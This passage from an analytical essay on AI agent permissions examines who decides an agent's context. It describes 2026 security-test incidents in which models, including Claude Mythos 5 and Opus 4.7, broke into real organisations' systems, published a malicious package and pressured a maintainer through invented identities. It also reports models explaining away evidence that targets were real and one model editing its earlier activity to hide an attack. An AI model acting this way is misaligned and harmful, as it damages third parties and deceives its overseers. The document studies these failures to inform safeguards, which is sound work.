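| Company policy lets the agent delete old records, but the user only asked for a sales summary. | Context-dependent deny | It blocks the command because it does not fit the request. |
| Policy bans deletion by default, but the user asked the agent to "clean up my test data" and the records are test data. | Context-dependent allow | It lets the command through or asks the user to approve it. |
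| The user asked for test data to be cleaned up, but the records seem to contain real customers' addresses. | Context-dependent defer | It suspends the command until a person or a further check settles the matter. |

Forbidden actions correspond to fixed rules, which context cannot change. In the "allow" class, context can permit an action that is normally banned, and in the "deny" class it can block one that is normally permitted. When the evidence conflicts, the layer can defer the decision, so it doesn't have to choose on unclear evidence. Deferral would have suited the coding agent at PocketOS, which could have waited before deleting anything.

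Applying the rules in the forbidden class can still depend on context. Errico says a fixed policy is enough to block actions such as deleting a production database (the live one that customers use). That is true if the company has listed its production databases and the layer can match the command against the list. If a command refers only to a storage volume with an uninformative name, the layer has to determine what the volume contains, which again requires classification. A ban on sending data to a known malicious address avoids this problem because the address appears in the command.

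Deferring every doubtful action to a person may protect a company less than deferring only a few dangerous ones. Agents can make hundreds of tool calls a minute, and Errico warns that people who face too many approval requests start to approve them without reading.

### Should conduct be the same everywhere?

If some rules are safer fixed, a developer might fix all of them. A system that behaved identically in every context could not do harm by mistaking one context for another. Nobody could unlock different behaviour by mislabelling the context, and the system's behaviour in tests would predict its behaviour in use. OpenAI gives the last of these reasons for its rule on side effects, saying the rule makes reliable behaviour and proper measurement possible.

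The objection is that identical conduct requires a single level of strictness, and no single level suits everyone. A strict level would obstruct legitimate work. Doctors need frank descriptions of injuries, and the Model Spec permits some sensitive content in medical contexts. Defenders need working attack code to check whether a fix works. OpenAI's *Changelog* shows that its Daybreak scheme gained two levels of access in August 2026, for approved defenders doing explicitly authorised work. Evaluators need models that will attempt an attack. A permissive level would serve all these people but would also give strangers the attack code.

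The 2026 security tests are a hard case for both positions. The models were supposed to attack a practice machine, but a configuration error let them reach real systems. Anthropic later found that the safety filters on its public models would have stopped the three incidents it studied in depth. But the filters triggered within the first 7,000 tokens (words or parts of words), while the model was still reading the instructions, probably because these described an attack exercise. Filters that strict would have blocked the tests themselves, so the case for exceptions is right on this point.

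Yet the models did not need to treat real and simulated systems differently to do the exercise. They needed only the owner's permission to attack the practice machine. When Anthropic recreated the situation with two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, each took a severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package or breaking into a third party's system, in about a third of runs, and only after stating that the environment was simulated. The environment was in fact simulated, so it is hard to know how they would act on real systems. But a model that becomes more destructive when it decides a setting is fake will do damage whenever it is wrong about that.

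The two positions are therefore largely compatible. A system's conduct can depend on what the owner has permitted without depending on whether the system thinks it is in a test. Testers lose little, because a tester who wants to see an agent wipe a disk can write "you may delete anything on this machine" instead of "this machine is not real".

Some errors would remain, such as the Claude model's assumption that a real company was in scope. A list of permitted targets might have corrected that assumption, but none of the prompts contained one. Tests would also predict less than under fully identical rules. A test with broad permissions shows only how a system behaves with those permissions, so the developer has to repeat it with ordinary ones.

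Consistency is also hard to train. Anthropic trained a model to behave well in ethical dilemmas similar to those in one of its tests, and the model's score on that test improved, but it did no better on separate audits that the training had not imitated. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories about AI systems behaving admirably carried over better to unfamiliar situations. This supports Anthropic's preference for explaining its reasons, at least as a way of training, but it does not show that a model trained this way needs no fixed rules.

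### Models that the published rules may not cover

Anthropic wrote the constitution for its main, generally available models, and says that some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. One of the models in the 2026 incidents was an internal research model, about as capable as Claude Mythos 5, and no public document clearly states which rules applied to it. OpenAI's broadest principles, such as never helping to create weapons of mass destruction, cover every deployment, but the Model Spec also doesn't set out which other rules a "rail free" test model keeps.

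The gap matters because specialised and internal models often have the most permissive rules. A researcher may have good reasons to study a model that refuses nothing, and publishing every detail of such a model could help people misuse it. A developer could still publish a short statement for each type of model, listing the fixed rules that still apply, the defaults it has changed and the people who may use the model. If the model no longer follows a fixed rule, the statement should name the outside control that replaces that rule, such as a sandbox without internet access.

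## Choosing who decides what the context is

Once a developer has settled which rules may change, somebody has to decide which context the system is in. The user, the operator, the developer, an outside body or the model itself could decide, or the technical environment (the network, logins and software around the model) could determine it. Those who know most about the situation often have the most to gain from classifying it in their favor, as in war, where no central authority classifies conflicts.

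### What each candidate knows and wants

Users usually know best why they are making a request. A security tester, for example, knows which company hired them. But a thief can claim to be a security tester in seconds, and has the most to gain from lying. Developers can close a dishonest user's account, but someone who signed up under a false name can often open another. Honest users may also know little about the systems involved. An employee who asks an agent to tidy a database may not know whether the agent has the login for a practice copy or the live one.

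The operator is more likely to know whether the agent's target is real, because it chose the agent's tools and, in a test, often built the target too. OpenAI's Model Spec advises operators to pass such details on, because a model should behave differently when its command line controls somebody's own computer than when it controls a disposable sandbox. An operator also has a contract, and often a business, to lose if it describes the context wrongly. But operators write their descriptions before the work starts and bear only part of the harm from a mistake. If a security firm saves itself an afternoon by calling a network a simulation without checking, and the network is real, the network's owner suffers the damage.

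The developer can check a customer's identity and compare behaviour across thousands of accounts, but it rarely sees the agreement between a security firm and a bank. It has an incentive to be lenient, because customers pay for models that refuse less, and an incentive to be strict, because one attack on a hospital could ruin its reputation. Vetting takes days or weeks, while safety filters work in seconds but assess the text of a request and can't check who owns a server. Courts, regulators and customers can hold a developer to account, but for much of a model's behaviour the only published standard is the developer's own.

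The model reads each file and server response as it arrives, often hours before a person does, but OpenAI says that a model rarely knows the user's full situation or intent, what will happen to its answer, or which safeguards exist outside it. When a business connects its own program to one of OpenAI's models, the model can't tell whether there is a separate user. A model has no financial stake in a wrong answer, but training that rewards finished tasks may incline it to interpret the situation in whatever way lets it continue. Nobody can sue or dismiss a model. The developer can retrain it, but only after the damage is done, and by then many copies may have made the same mistake.

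OpenAI has another reason to limit a model's discretion. If it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on what is good for society, it would in effect be settling moral questions for everyone who uses the models. This objection is weaker when a model is judging whether a database is live, because that is a question of fact.

An outside body, such as a government institute or an auditor, has no product to sell or test to finish. It is too slow to rule on an agent's next command, so it is better suited to setting standards beforehand and reviewing records afterwards. It also depends on the developer for access unless the law gives it a right to inspect. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) describes the first time Anthropic left the UK's AI Security Institute out of testing a model before release.

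Before every command, the technical environment can establish exactly where a connection leads and which login the agent is using, but not whether the server's owner agreed. Errico specifies a security layer on the assumption that an attacker may already control the model, since agents read emails and web pages that can carry hidden instructions. The layer can also catch suspicious combinations of actions. Reading customer records and sending an email may each be fine, but an agent that sends an email right after reading the records may be leaking them. The layer writes a tamper-evident receipt for each action, so a reviewer can later work out what it allowed and why.

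People still configure the environment, and they make mistakes. A signed statement that a network is sealed goes out of date if an engineer later opens a connection. The software should therefore also test the seal before a run by trying to reach outside addresses, and refuse to start if any respond. Having a person approve each step doesn't remove the problem. Errico notes that attackers can forge approval prompts so that the person sees one action and approves another.

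No candidate has enough information to decide the context alone, so it is better to give each the part it can judge. The owner of a machine grants permission, the operator turns that permission into a written scope, and the environment blocks everything outside that scope. The developer decides which customers may use its most permissive models. The model watches for facts that don't fit what the others have told it.

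### Whose instructions prevail

AI companies already divide some of this authority by ranking instructions. The Model Spec puts OpenAI's root and system rules first, then instructions from operators (whom it calls "developers"), then instructions from users, and last the guidelines that context can override without an explicit instruction. Web pages, files, tool results and the model's own earlier messages have no authority. If a web page contains an instruction to forward the user's emails, an agent should treat it as information about the page, unless someone with authority has told the agent to follow instructions found there.

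A ranking like this determines whose instructions an agent follows, but it can't establish whether a description of the context is true. An operator outranks a file on a server, so an agent doesn't have to obey an instruction in the file to stop. But if the operator has described the server as a practice target and the file contains this month's payroll, the file is still evidence that the operator is wrong. The Model Spec leaves some room for this, since a model should not follow an instruction that it suspects is a mistake. In one of its examples, a user tells an agent to apply the security procedures on the company's internal wiki, which an attacker has altered. The altered procedures call for switching off two-factor authentication, and the agent should ask the user to confirm before making any such change.

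Anthropic's constitution has a looser ranking, in which Anthropic generally gets the most trust, then operators, then users. But users keep some protections that no operator can remove, and an operator who gives clearly harmful instructions loses trust. Claude should treat an operator roughly as an employee treats a reasonably trusted employer, and a user as a reasonably trusted adult member of the public. If another AI agent relays a person's approval for an action it lacks the authority to approve itself, Claude should treat the message as a report that approval was given, and check it if the action could do serious harm.

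The two companies also weigh unverified claims differently. OpenAI looks mainly at what the user wants. Its models should assume good intentions when a request is ambiguous, so a user who claims to own a shop can get a list of common shoplifting methods. For restricted material, such as instructions for making weapons, the user's reason makes no difference, however good it is. The model should not question users about their intentions to decide whether to refuse, and a dishonest user would give a convenient answer anyway.

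Another example in the Model Spec shows that a user's self-description proves little. A man gives his age, mentions two young daughters and asks the model to change his mind about a candidate. The model should offer general arguments without tailoring them to him. OpenAI points out that otherwise anyone could get tailored persuasion by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate.

Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message, and to choose the response that works best across all of them. A claim to be a doctor makes an honest purpose more likely, and if the claim is false, the person who made it bears part of the responsibility. That may be enough to justify answering a question about drug doses, but Claude may need to refuse the most dangerous requests even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer.

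The constitution also calls for more scrutiny of requests that unlock behaviour than of requests for more care. If a user pastes in text that supposedly comes from the operator, Claude should trust it no more than the user's own words unless something confirms its source. But Claude can follow the text if it only calls for more caution, because Claude would be more cautious if the user asked.

### Access for verified users

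Because a typed claim proves little, OpenAI and Anthropic vet some customers in advance. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot of this vetting in February, alongside the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. By April, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), OpenAI was adding tiers so that more defenders could use its tools, while Anthropic had given Claude Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations because it considered the model too good at exploiting security flaws for wide release.

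They have since moved closer together. In October Anthropic merged its restricted programme for organisations that secure critical software with its broader one for security professionals, which until then had a single level of access. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that its general models block most cyber work, and that every tier of the new programme includes Claude Mythos 5.1, the successor to the model it had held back. OpenAI's programme is now called Daybreak.

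| Tier | Who can apply | Work it is meant for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Defence, such as malware analysis, incident response and checking that fixes work |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations only | Authorised break-in tests and writing attack programs |
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Defence, such as security monitoring, incident response and malware analysis |
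| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations only | Authorised break-in tests |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations only | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |

An individual who wants Daybreak Blue must be at least 18, pay for a suitable plan, pass an identity check and register a physical security key. OpenAI may still turn the applicant down after considering the risk and the intended work. Anthropic asks for identity details, a description of the security work and a declaration that the applicant has the security controls for the tier. Participants must also let Anthropic retain their data. According to the Korean summary *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), holders of Defense Access have until 15 December 2026 to adopt sign-in methods that resist phishing and to stop using API keys, the codes that let one program log in to another.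 These sign-in rules matter because anyone who steals a vetted account also gets its access.

Approval does not unlock every model or every kind of work. As of November 2026, Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but OpenAI's stronger GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the customer has Red. Organisations with Red still need separate approval for the specialised model GPT-6 Cyber. Some work is off limits to everyone. Cycode, a security company in Anthropic's programme, gives ransomware and mass data theft as examples.

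OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) measures how much difference the access tiers make. OpenAI gave its models advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several weaknesses into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red access, completed 95.0%. Blue access removes the filters around the model, but GPT-5.6 Sol has also learned to refuse such requests, so Blue access makes almost no difference for this kind of work.

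With Red, OpenAI has largely decided the context by the time it approves the customer, because GPT-5.6-Cyber then refuses very little. The completion rate doesn't measure whether the model can tell an authorised target from an unauthorised one. OpenAI advises customers to specify the systems and actions they have authorised, and to enforce those limits with software. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, published in November 2026, describes a newer model trained to stay within the scope that researchers set, which would return some of the decision to the model.

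A small change in the default setting also affects who decides. On earlier models, a program that didn't specify a Daybreak tier got the most permissive one available to it. From GPT-6.1 Terra onwards, such a program keeps the standard refusals, so somebody has to choose the permissive rules.

### The case for a stricter-only override

Verified access lets people loosen the rules, but it gives the model no way to respond when the situation doesn't match the label. A stricter-only override provides one by letting the model set aside a context label to follow stricter rules, but never looser ones. If an operator calls a server a practice target but the model finds real payslips on it, the model may stop. If the operator says the server is live but it looks fake, the model still follows the rules for live servers.

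The argument for it has three premises:

1. Context labels are sometimes wrong.
2. The model sometimes sees facts that the person who wrote the label did not.
3. Mistakes that loosen the rules usually do more harm than mistakes that tighten them.

Labels can be wrong without anyone lying. The testers who told Claude models in 2026 that they had no internet access were mistaken about the network. Operators also reuse old prompts, which may not describe the current server accurately.

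Whether the model has more information than the labeller depends on the fact in question. The model may well be the first to find that a server holds real payslips, but it can't see a contract signed in an office. It can therefore often tell that a target is real, but much less often that an attack on it is unauthorised, so it should usually pause and ask.

The premise about harm holds best for irreversible actions, such as deleting a database. It is weakest in an emergency, when delay does damage, as Hugging Face staff found when commercial models refused to read their attack logs.

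These premises alone don't rule out loosening the rules when the model's evidence is excellent, as it occasionally will be. The model still shouldn't loosen them, because other people can control what an agent reads. If an agent would carry out an attack once convinced it was in a simulation, an attacker would only have to plant convincing evidence. Under a one-way rule, planted evidence can at worst make the agent stop. That can still do harm, because an intruder could scatter fake customer records across a machine to keep a defender's agent away from it.

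Applying stricter rules also has to mean doing less. An agent that concludes its operator is lying does not gain permission to lock the operator out or report them. The Model Spec rules out acting as an enforcer of law or morality. In one of its examples, a user describes a stranger lingering outside at night, and the model should tell the user to call emergency services, without claiming to call the police itself.

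Parts of this principle are already in use. Anthropic's constitution applies it to text of uncertain origin, as described above. ChatGPT estimates users' ages and, according to GuardML's blog post *OpenAI's Under-18 Principles*, applies the rules for under-18s when the estimate is uncertain.

### Objections to the override

Testers might object that the override would spoil their work, because a test of how much damage a model can do works best when the target looks real, and a model that stops for that reason will seem weaker than it is. Testers can avoid most of this by granting permission instead of calling the machine a simulation, since finding payslips on the machine doesn't contradict its owner's permission. They should also count stops separately from failures, or their results will understate what the model could do if somebody trained the override out of it. If the test is meant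 to show whether a model notices a false label, a stop is a useful result.

Overcaution is a more serious worry, because small error rates add up over a long run. Suppose an agent takes 2,000 actions and has a one-in-a-thousand chance at each of wrongly deciding that its label is false. If the errors are independent, it will stop needlessly at least once in about 86% of runs. If it checks only the 20 actions that would be hardest to undo, the figure falls to about 2%. The override should therefore apply to a short list of dangerous actions and depend on specific facts, such as a customer's name in a file, rather than a general feeling that the work looks suspicious. The agent can also hold back one action and carry on with the rest.

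Another risk is rewarding people who hide their purpose. The Model Spec already has this problem. A user who asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a one-metre radius gets the answer, unless they add that they want to build it. If information can only count against users, sensible users will volunteer less of it. Defenders who mentioned their authorisation faced a similar penalty in the study by Campbell and colleagues.

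The override doesn't have to make this worse. Permissive rules apply only when somebody grants permission, so a user who hides their purpose gets only the help available to everyone. A claim of authorisation that the model can't check should never count against the user. Verified access then gives honest users a reason to explain their purpose, but not all of them can get it. For example, a freelance tester with a signed contract from a bank can't get either company's tier for break-in tests by applying as an individual.

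### A label that does not match the facts

Suppose a company makes booking software for clinics. One of its engineers sets up an agent and writes in its standing instructions that it is working on a test copy of the appointments database. A colleague asks the agent to wipe the database and load sample data. Before starting, the agent notices that the newest booking is forty seconds old and that the system is sending reminders to patients' phones.

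If the user decides what the context is, the agent asks the colleague, who has heard that the database is a test copy and says so. The agent then wipes it. If the operator's label is binding, the agent wipes the database without asking. The company will know afterwards who wrote the label, but that will do little to help a patient whose appointment was deleted.

The developer can't tell which database this is either, even if it vetted the company thoroughly, and the command would look ordinary to a safety filter. An outside inspector might have required separate logins for test and live systems the year before. Otherwise, the inspector would learn of the loss only afterward, from a report.

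Letting the technical environment decide could give the best result. If the agent's login works only on the test copy, the live database rejects the command and nobody has to judge which context the agent is in. But if somebody put the live login into the test settings by mistake, which would explain how the agent reached the live database, the command succeeds.

A model with full discretion might stop, or it might carry on, reasoning that a good test copy would replay old bookings and send fake reminders. In another case, the same discretion would let it ignore a warning that a database is live.

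Under the stricter-only override, the agent leaves the database unchanged, reports the recent booking and the reminders, and offers to load the sample data into a new, empty database. If the bookings were a replay, the engineers lose a few minutes.

If the engineer replies, "It's a test copy, go ahead," that only repeats the label. The agent should ask for information that bears on the conflict, such as the name of the test database, which it can compare with the one it is connected to. If the engineer instead says that the database is live, but that the clinics have closed and want their records erased, the label no longer matters. The agent has to find out whether the engineer has the authority to approve the erasure.

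## When the model decides for itself: the cybersecurity test incidents of 2026

A stricter-only override helps only if the model acts on the facts it finds. In several security tests in 2026, models had no such rule. Their instructions misdescribed the context or did not state its limits, and the models decided for themselves what they were attacking.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered Hugging Face's live systems. Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own security test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported three incidents in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, while gathering records for METR, an independent organisation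 that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, covers all four and reports that a wider search of about 481 million records found nothing else of similar severity.

### One false label, four incidents

All four incidents took place in capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, an outside testing company. In its prompts, Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation and had no internet access. It gave each model a target but didn't say which other systems were off limits. The companies in the exercises were fictional, but the machines were connected to the internet because Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other, and neither noticed. The safety filters were off, but the models still had their ordinary safety training.

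In three of the four cases, the exercise had stalled before the model looked further afield.

| Model | How it left the exercise | How its reasoning described the real systems | How the session ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It chose a plan that involved publishing a harmful software package on a public registry. | As a simulation | Time ran out while it was preparing another package. |
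| Internal research model | Its practice target shut down automatically after 24 hours, and it went looking for the target elsewhere. | As a replica of the internet, containing other players' practice machines | It recognised a real company and stopped. |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It could not find the flag, then came across a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one. | As real, but part of the exercise | The company's system stopped responding. |
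| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally cut itself off from its target and could not abort the task. | As part of the exercise | It used up its allowance of tokens. |

The damage varied. Mythos 5's package was on the registry for less than an hour, but 15 outside machines installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them. One machine leaked a login, which the model used to enter that company's live database. Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company in four separate runs, and in the worst of them it downloaded users' records and deleted an account. The research model took files from one company, and the Opus 4.6 version read one person's private information. When Anthropic disclosed the first three incidents, it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

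Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had a goal beyond capturing the flag, worked with other agents, or tried to hide what it had done. Each model misjudged its context in a different way.

### Mythos 5 explained away the signs of a real system

Mythos 5 reached the internet at about action 30 of nearly 1,900. At action 81 it wrote that the registry's defences against automated sign-ups looked like those of the real internet. It then wrote that publishing the package on a real registry would be an attack and "NOT okay", but later concluded that it was probably in a simulation. Anthropic records two of its reasons. The model did not recognise the authorities that had issued the websites' security certificates, although they were genuine. It also took the date on the computers, 2026, as proof that the environment was staged, although the date was correct. When outside machines started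 installing the package, the model described them in its reasoning as scripted actors.

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 could have read the evidence correctly by showing the result of each action in the session, on its own, to a fresh copy of the model. The fresh copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. In the session itself, the model's reasoning clearly treated only three results (1.1%) as signs of the real internet. It described 72% as part of the simulation and did not address whether the other 27% were real.

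The fresh copies in this comparison lacked the session's history, but they were also asked a direct question that nobody asked the model during the session, which may explain some of the gap. It cannot explain the 72%, because in those cases the model did take a position, nearly always the same one. It would also help to know how often fresh copies mistake a good simulation for a real system, since designers try to make these exercises look real.

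Anthropic also paused the recorded session at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged in about 88% of its answers that they might. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and almost to zero after the first compaction, when software replaced the earlier record of the session with a summary so that the model could keep working. After a second compaction, it rose to about 40% before settling near 30%. The model's stated view of its context therefore depended partly on how far it had gone with its plan and on how earlier events were summarized.

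The wording of the question affects answers like these, so they are an imperfect measure of what a model believes. When Anthropic described the question as a private note that no operator would read, the share of answers admitting possible harm rose from 13% to 27%. Admitting possible harm also rarely led to restraint. When the model conceded some chance of real harm (5% in one case) and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the concession 56% of the time and stopped or narrowed its actions only 7% of the time.

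#### Changing the evidence

Resampling is a more direct way to find out what drives a model's behaviour. It means rerunning the model from a chosen point in a recorded session, often with the evidence edited. Anthropic reran Mythos 5 for five turns from two points, one where the model was still surveying what it could reach and one where it was about to commit to publishing the package. The researchers edited the preceding results to include signs of a real system, such as genuine certificate details, or signs of a fake one.

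At the second point, signs of reality made the model more likely to write in its reasoning that the target might be real, from about 11% of reruns to 88%. But the model still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of reruns, whichever signs it saw. At the first point, it did so in roughly 74% to 89% of reruns, and the edits had no significant effect. In one rerun, the model wrote that the registry looked real, or else was a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

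Anthropic then told the model directly, in one line added to the latest result, that the machine at the other end was live on the public internet and not a replica. After that, the model never published the package by its original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated place to publish it instead.

So Mythos 5 did apply a rule against attacking real systems once the evidence left no room to argue that they weren't real. When the evidence was weaker, it noted the doubt and continued. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants the model to decide its own context, because there is rarely a clear sign that a server is live. If a stricter-only override applies only when the model concludes that its label is false, a model that reasons like Mythos 5 will seldom trigger it. The developer could instead list specific facts, such as a payment page or a stranger's login, that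 require the model to pause even if it has an explanation for them.

Resampling has limits too. An edited record may contain oddities that a real session would not, and in longer reruns another Claude model had to invent the result of each action. The reruns also start partway through a session, so the model may behave badly partly because it is continuing what is already in the record. Anthropic suspects that this tendency contributed to the original incident, because a reminder of the task's scope lost much of its effect within a few turns. Language models also graded most of the outputs, so Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single rate, since a badly calibrated grader would distort both in much the same way.

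#### Did the model believe what it wrote?

Anthropic also examined Mythos 5's internal activity with two tools. One measures how closely the activity at a given moment resembles the pattern that usually comes before a particular word. Patterns for words of doubt, such as "perhaps", were slightly more common where the model called its environment simulated (11.6% of positions, against 8.2% in comparable text). The other tool produces a written description of the activity. Anthropic used it to examine 234 actions where the model explicitly called the environment simulated, and in 44 of them the description indicated that the environment was real.

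These results may indicate that the model's written certainty did not match its internal state. But the first tool's output can include fabrications and the second produces only single words, so the evidence is weak according to Anthropic, which also found no sign that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. A developer deciding how much discretion to give a model does not need to settle whether Mythos 5 was sincere, because its statement that it was in a simulation was a bad guide to its context either way.

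### The research model tested the question and misread the answer

The internal research model was more careful, using roughly 50,000 tokens after its practice target disappeared to investigate whether the internet it had found was real. Some of the evidence was ambiguous. The security certificates were genuine, but a well-known public storage area seemed to be missing, and some replies came back faster than the model judged possible over a real connection. It concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet.

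Anthropic repeated the test with isolated evidence, and a separate copy of the research model judged that 66% of the evidence from this period pointed to a real system. In its own reasoning, the model had treated 31% as signs of a real system, 38% as signs of a simulated one and 24% as ambiguous, and had taken no position on the rest. When Anthropic reran the whole investigation, the model reached the wrong conclusion 75% of the time, so the original mistake was not just bad luck.

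The gap is much smaller than for Mythos 5, but the two results are not directly comparable because the research model's figures cover only the period when it was weighing this question, while those for Mythos 5 cover a session in which it hardly debated the matter. The research model also more readily admitted the problem. When a researcher suggested that it had been accepting evidence for a simulation and explaining away the rest, it conceded at least some bias in every answer and revised its conclusion in 28% of them. The question was leading, so some of these concessions may only reflect a tendency to agree with the questioner.

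Much later, the model found a real company's name in the system it had broken into, declared the company out of scope and stopped. Anthropic reran the session from that point for up to ten actions at a time, and the model backed off in only 5.5% of reruns. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each further set of ten actions, about half of such sessions would still be going after 120 actions. If the chances were not independent, the model might never stop in some sessions. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

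The real name did matter, since the model never backed off when the researchers replaced the name with a fictional one. The researchers also wrote the start of the model's reasoning for it. The model stopped every time if the inserted text said that the company was real, and never if it said that the internet was simulated. The model's actions therefore depended heavily on how its reasoning classified the situation, which is why a biased classification was so damaging.

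In another set of reruns, the researchers gave the model only unambiguous evidence that its surroundings were real. It left the real targets alone, but in every rerun it started searching for other, simulated ones. A model that keeps searching has more chances to mistake a real system for a practice one. The model behaved differently when Anthropic gave it an explicit way to end the task.

### Opus 4.7 knew the target was real and assumed it had permission

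In its reasoning, Opus 4.7 called the company's website real and the people in its database real users. When Anthropic paused the session and asked, the model said 89% of the time that the company was a real operating business, but also said 75% of the time that it had permission to access the system. When asked to divide its confidence between three explanations, it gave on average 47% to a real company that had made an arrangement with the organisers, 27% to a system built for the exercise and 25% to an unrelated company.

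Nobody had told the model about any such arrangement. It had inferred one because it could reach the website from the exercise network and because the company shared a name with its fictional target. In reruns of the key moments, questions about who owned the system or whether the model had permission appeared in its reasoning only 1.5% of the time.

Anthropic edited the record to see which kind of information would change the model's behavior. The table shows the share of reruns in which the model acted against the company.

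| What the researchers added | Only read pages or user data | Changed data, scanned the system or tried to get past its access controls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.9% | 20.8% | About 69% |
| A registration record showing that the business had existed for years | 50% | 16.7% | About 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% | About 23% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

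The registration record made almost no difference, as Anthropic had expected, because the model already accepted that the company was real. The two messages about permission made a large difference, but the reruns can't show exactly why. A prohibition gives the model an instruction as well as a fact, so Opus 4.7 may have changed its mind about whether it was authorised, or it may simply have obeyed the instruction.

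The model's answers to a second question suggest that an agent should have to name the person who authorised an attack before starting it. When Anthropic asked who specifically had granted the permission, and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it did not. That question is also leading, so the 100% rate probably overstates the model's judgment. Even so, having to name a person makes the agent look for a fact, when it could simply guess if asked only whether it is authorised.

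### Opus 4.6 tried to stop and could not

The early version of Opus 4.6 made its own target unreachable by giving it the same network address as another machine. It recognised that it could no longer solve the exercise and issued the command to abort. The command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured the software that ran the test. The model tried to give up seven more times during the session. Between these attempts, it looked for other ways to reach the target, found the route to the internet and broke into a stranger's machine.

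None of the model's reasoning described the environment as simulated, but 87% of its reasoning passages treated the attacks as aimed at machines that were part of the exercise. Only 1% raised the possibility that the machines belonged to someone unconnected with it, and none addressed whether the attacks were authorised. A model can therefore misjudge which targets are in scope without concluding that its environment is simulated.

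Anthropic is less concerned about this incident than about the others, mainly because the model tried to abort. Anthropic has also studied this incident less, because it found the case late and the model was an early version of an older one. The attempts to abort count in the model's favour, but they did not protect the machine's owner, so developers have to make sure that an agent can stop when stopping is its only safe course.

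### The UK test, where internet access was intended

On 28 July 2026, security staff at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had been running a security challenge on simulated networks, with 122 runs across seven models. In 10 of those runs, models took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine of that model's 43 runs.

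Unlike Anthropic, AISI had connected the models to the internet on purpose, so that they could download tools and the test would reflect what a capable human attacker could do. It had also switched off the safety filters. It had not told the models to avoid deceiving people or using the internet for attacks. AISI says such instructions had not clearly seemed necessary for models with safety training.

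In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It used several invented identities to press the maintainer, who approves changes to the project, to accept the code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were alert.

Some of this behaviour went beyond what Anthropic had found in its own four incidents. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. One agent posted public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge. Later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left behind.

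AISI's own mistakes contributed to the incidents. In a number of runs, an error in the prompt led the model to believe it could not solve the challenge within the intended limits. But models also attacked outsiders in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly, so the error only partly explains the attacks.

#### Clarifications that did not stop the attack

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined the worst session for AISI. The researchers started from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, and edited the summary it would read before continuing. The original summary used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people and systems, so they first replaced these with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real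 person unconnected with the test and that the model was on the real internet. A simulator with no internet access supplied the results of the model's actions for up to 50 turns.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when asked, that the attack would do harm and was out of scope. Yet with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 reruns. After the researchers added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25. These counts include reruns in which the model only prepared for an attack.

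This looks inconsistent with Anthropic's finding that a single plain line ended Mythos 5's original plan, but the placement and timing of the clarifications may explain the difference. Anthropic put its line in the most recent result, before the model had committed to publishing anything. Järviniemi and colleagues put theirs in a long summary, after the model had begun acting against the maintainer. If so, a fact about context has more effect when the model reads it just before a dangerous action than when it is somewhere in the notes.

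Other models showed the same gap between answers and actions as Mythos 5. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in conditions where they said, if asked, that it would harm a real person. The result depends somewhat on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5).

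#### Bad arguments that all pointed one way

Järviniemi and colleagues also collected 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a project file containing instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was a planted character. Many human programmers use such assistants, so the file was no evidence either way. In 34% of its answers, Mythos 5 argued that the exercise had to be solvable and that the maintainer must therefore be part of it. This assumes that attacking the maintainer was the intended solution, which was the point in doubt.

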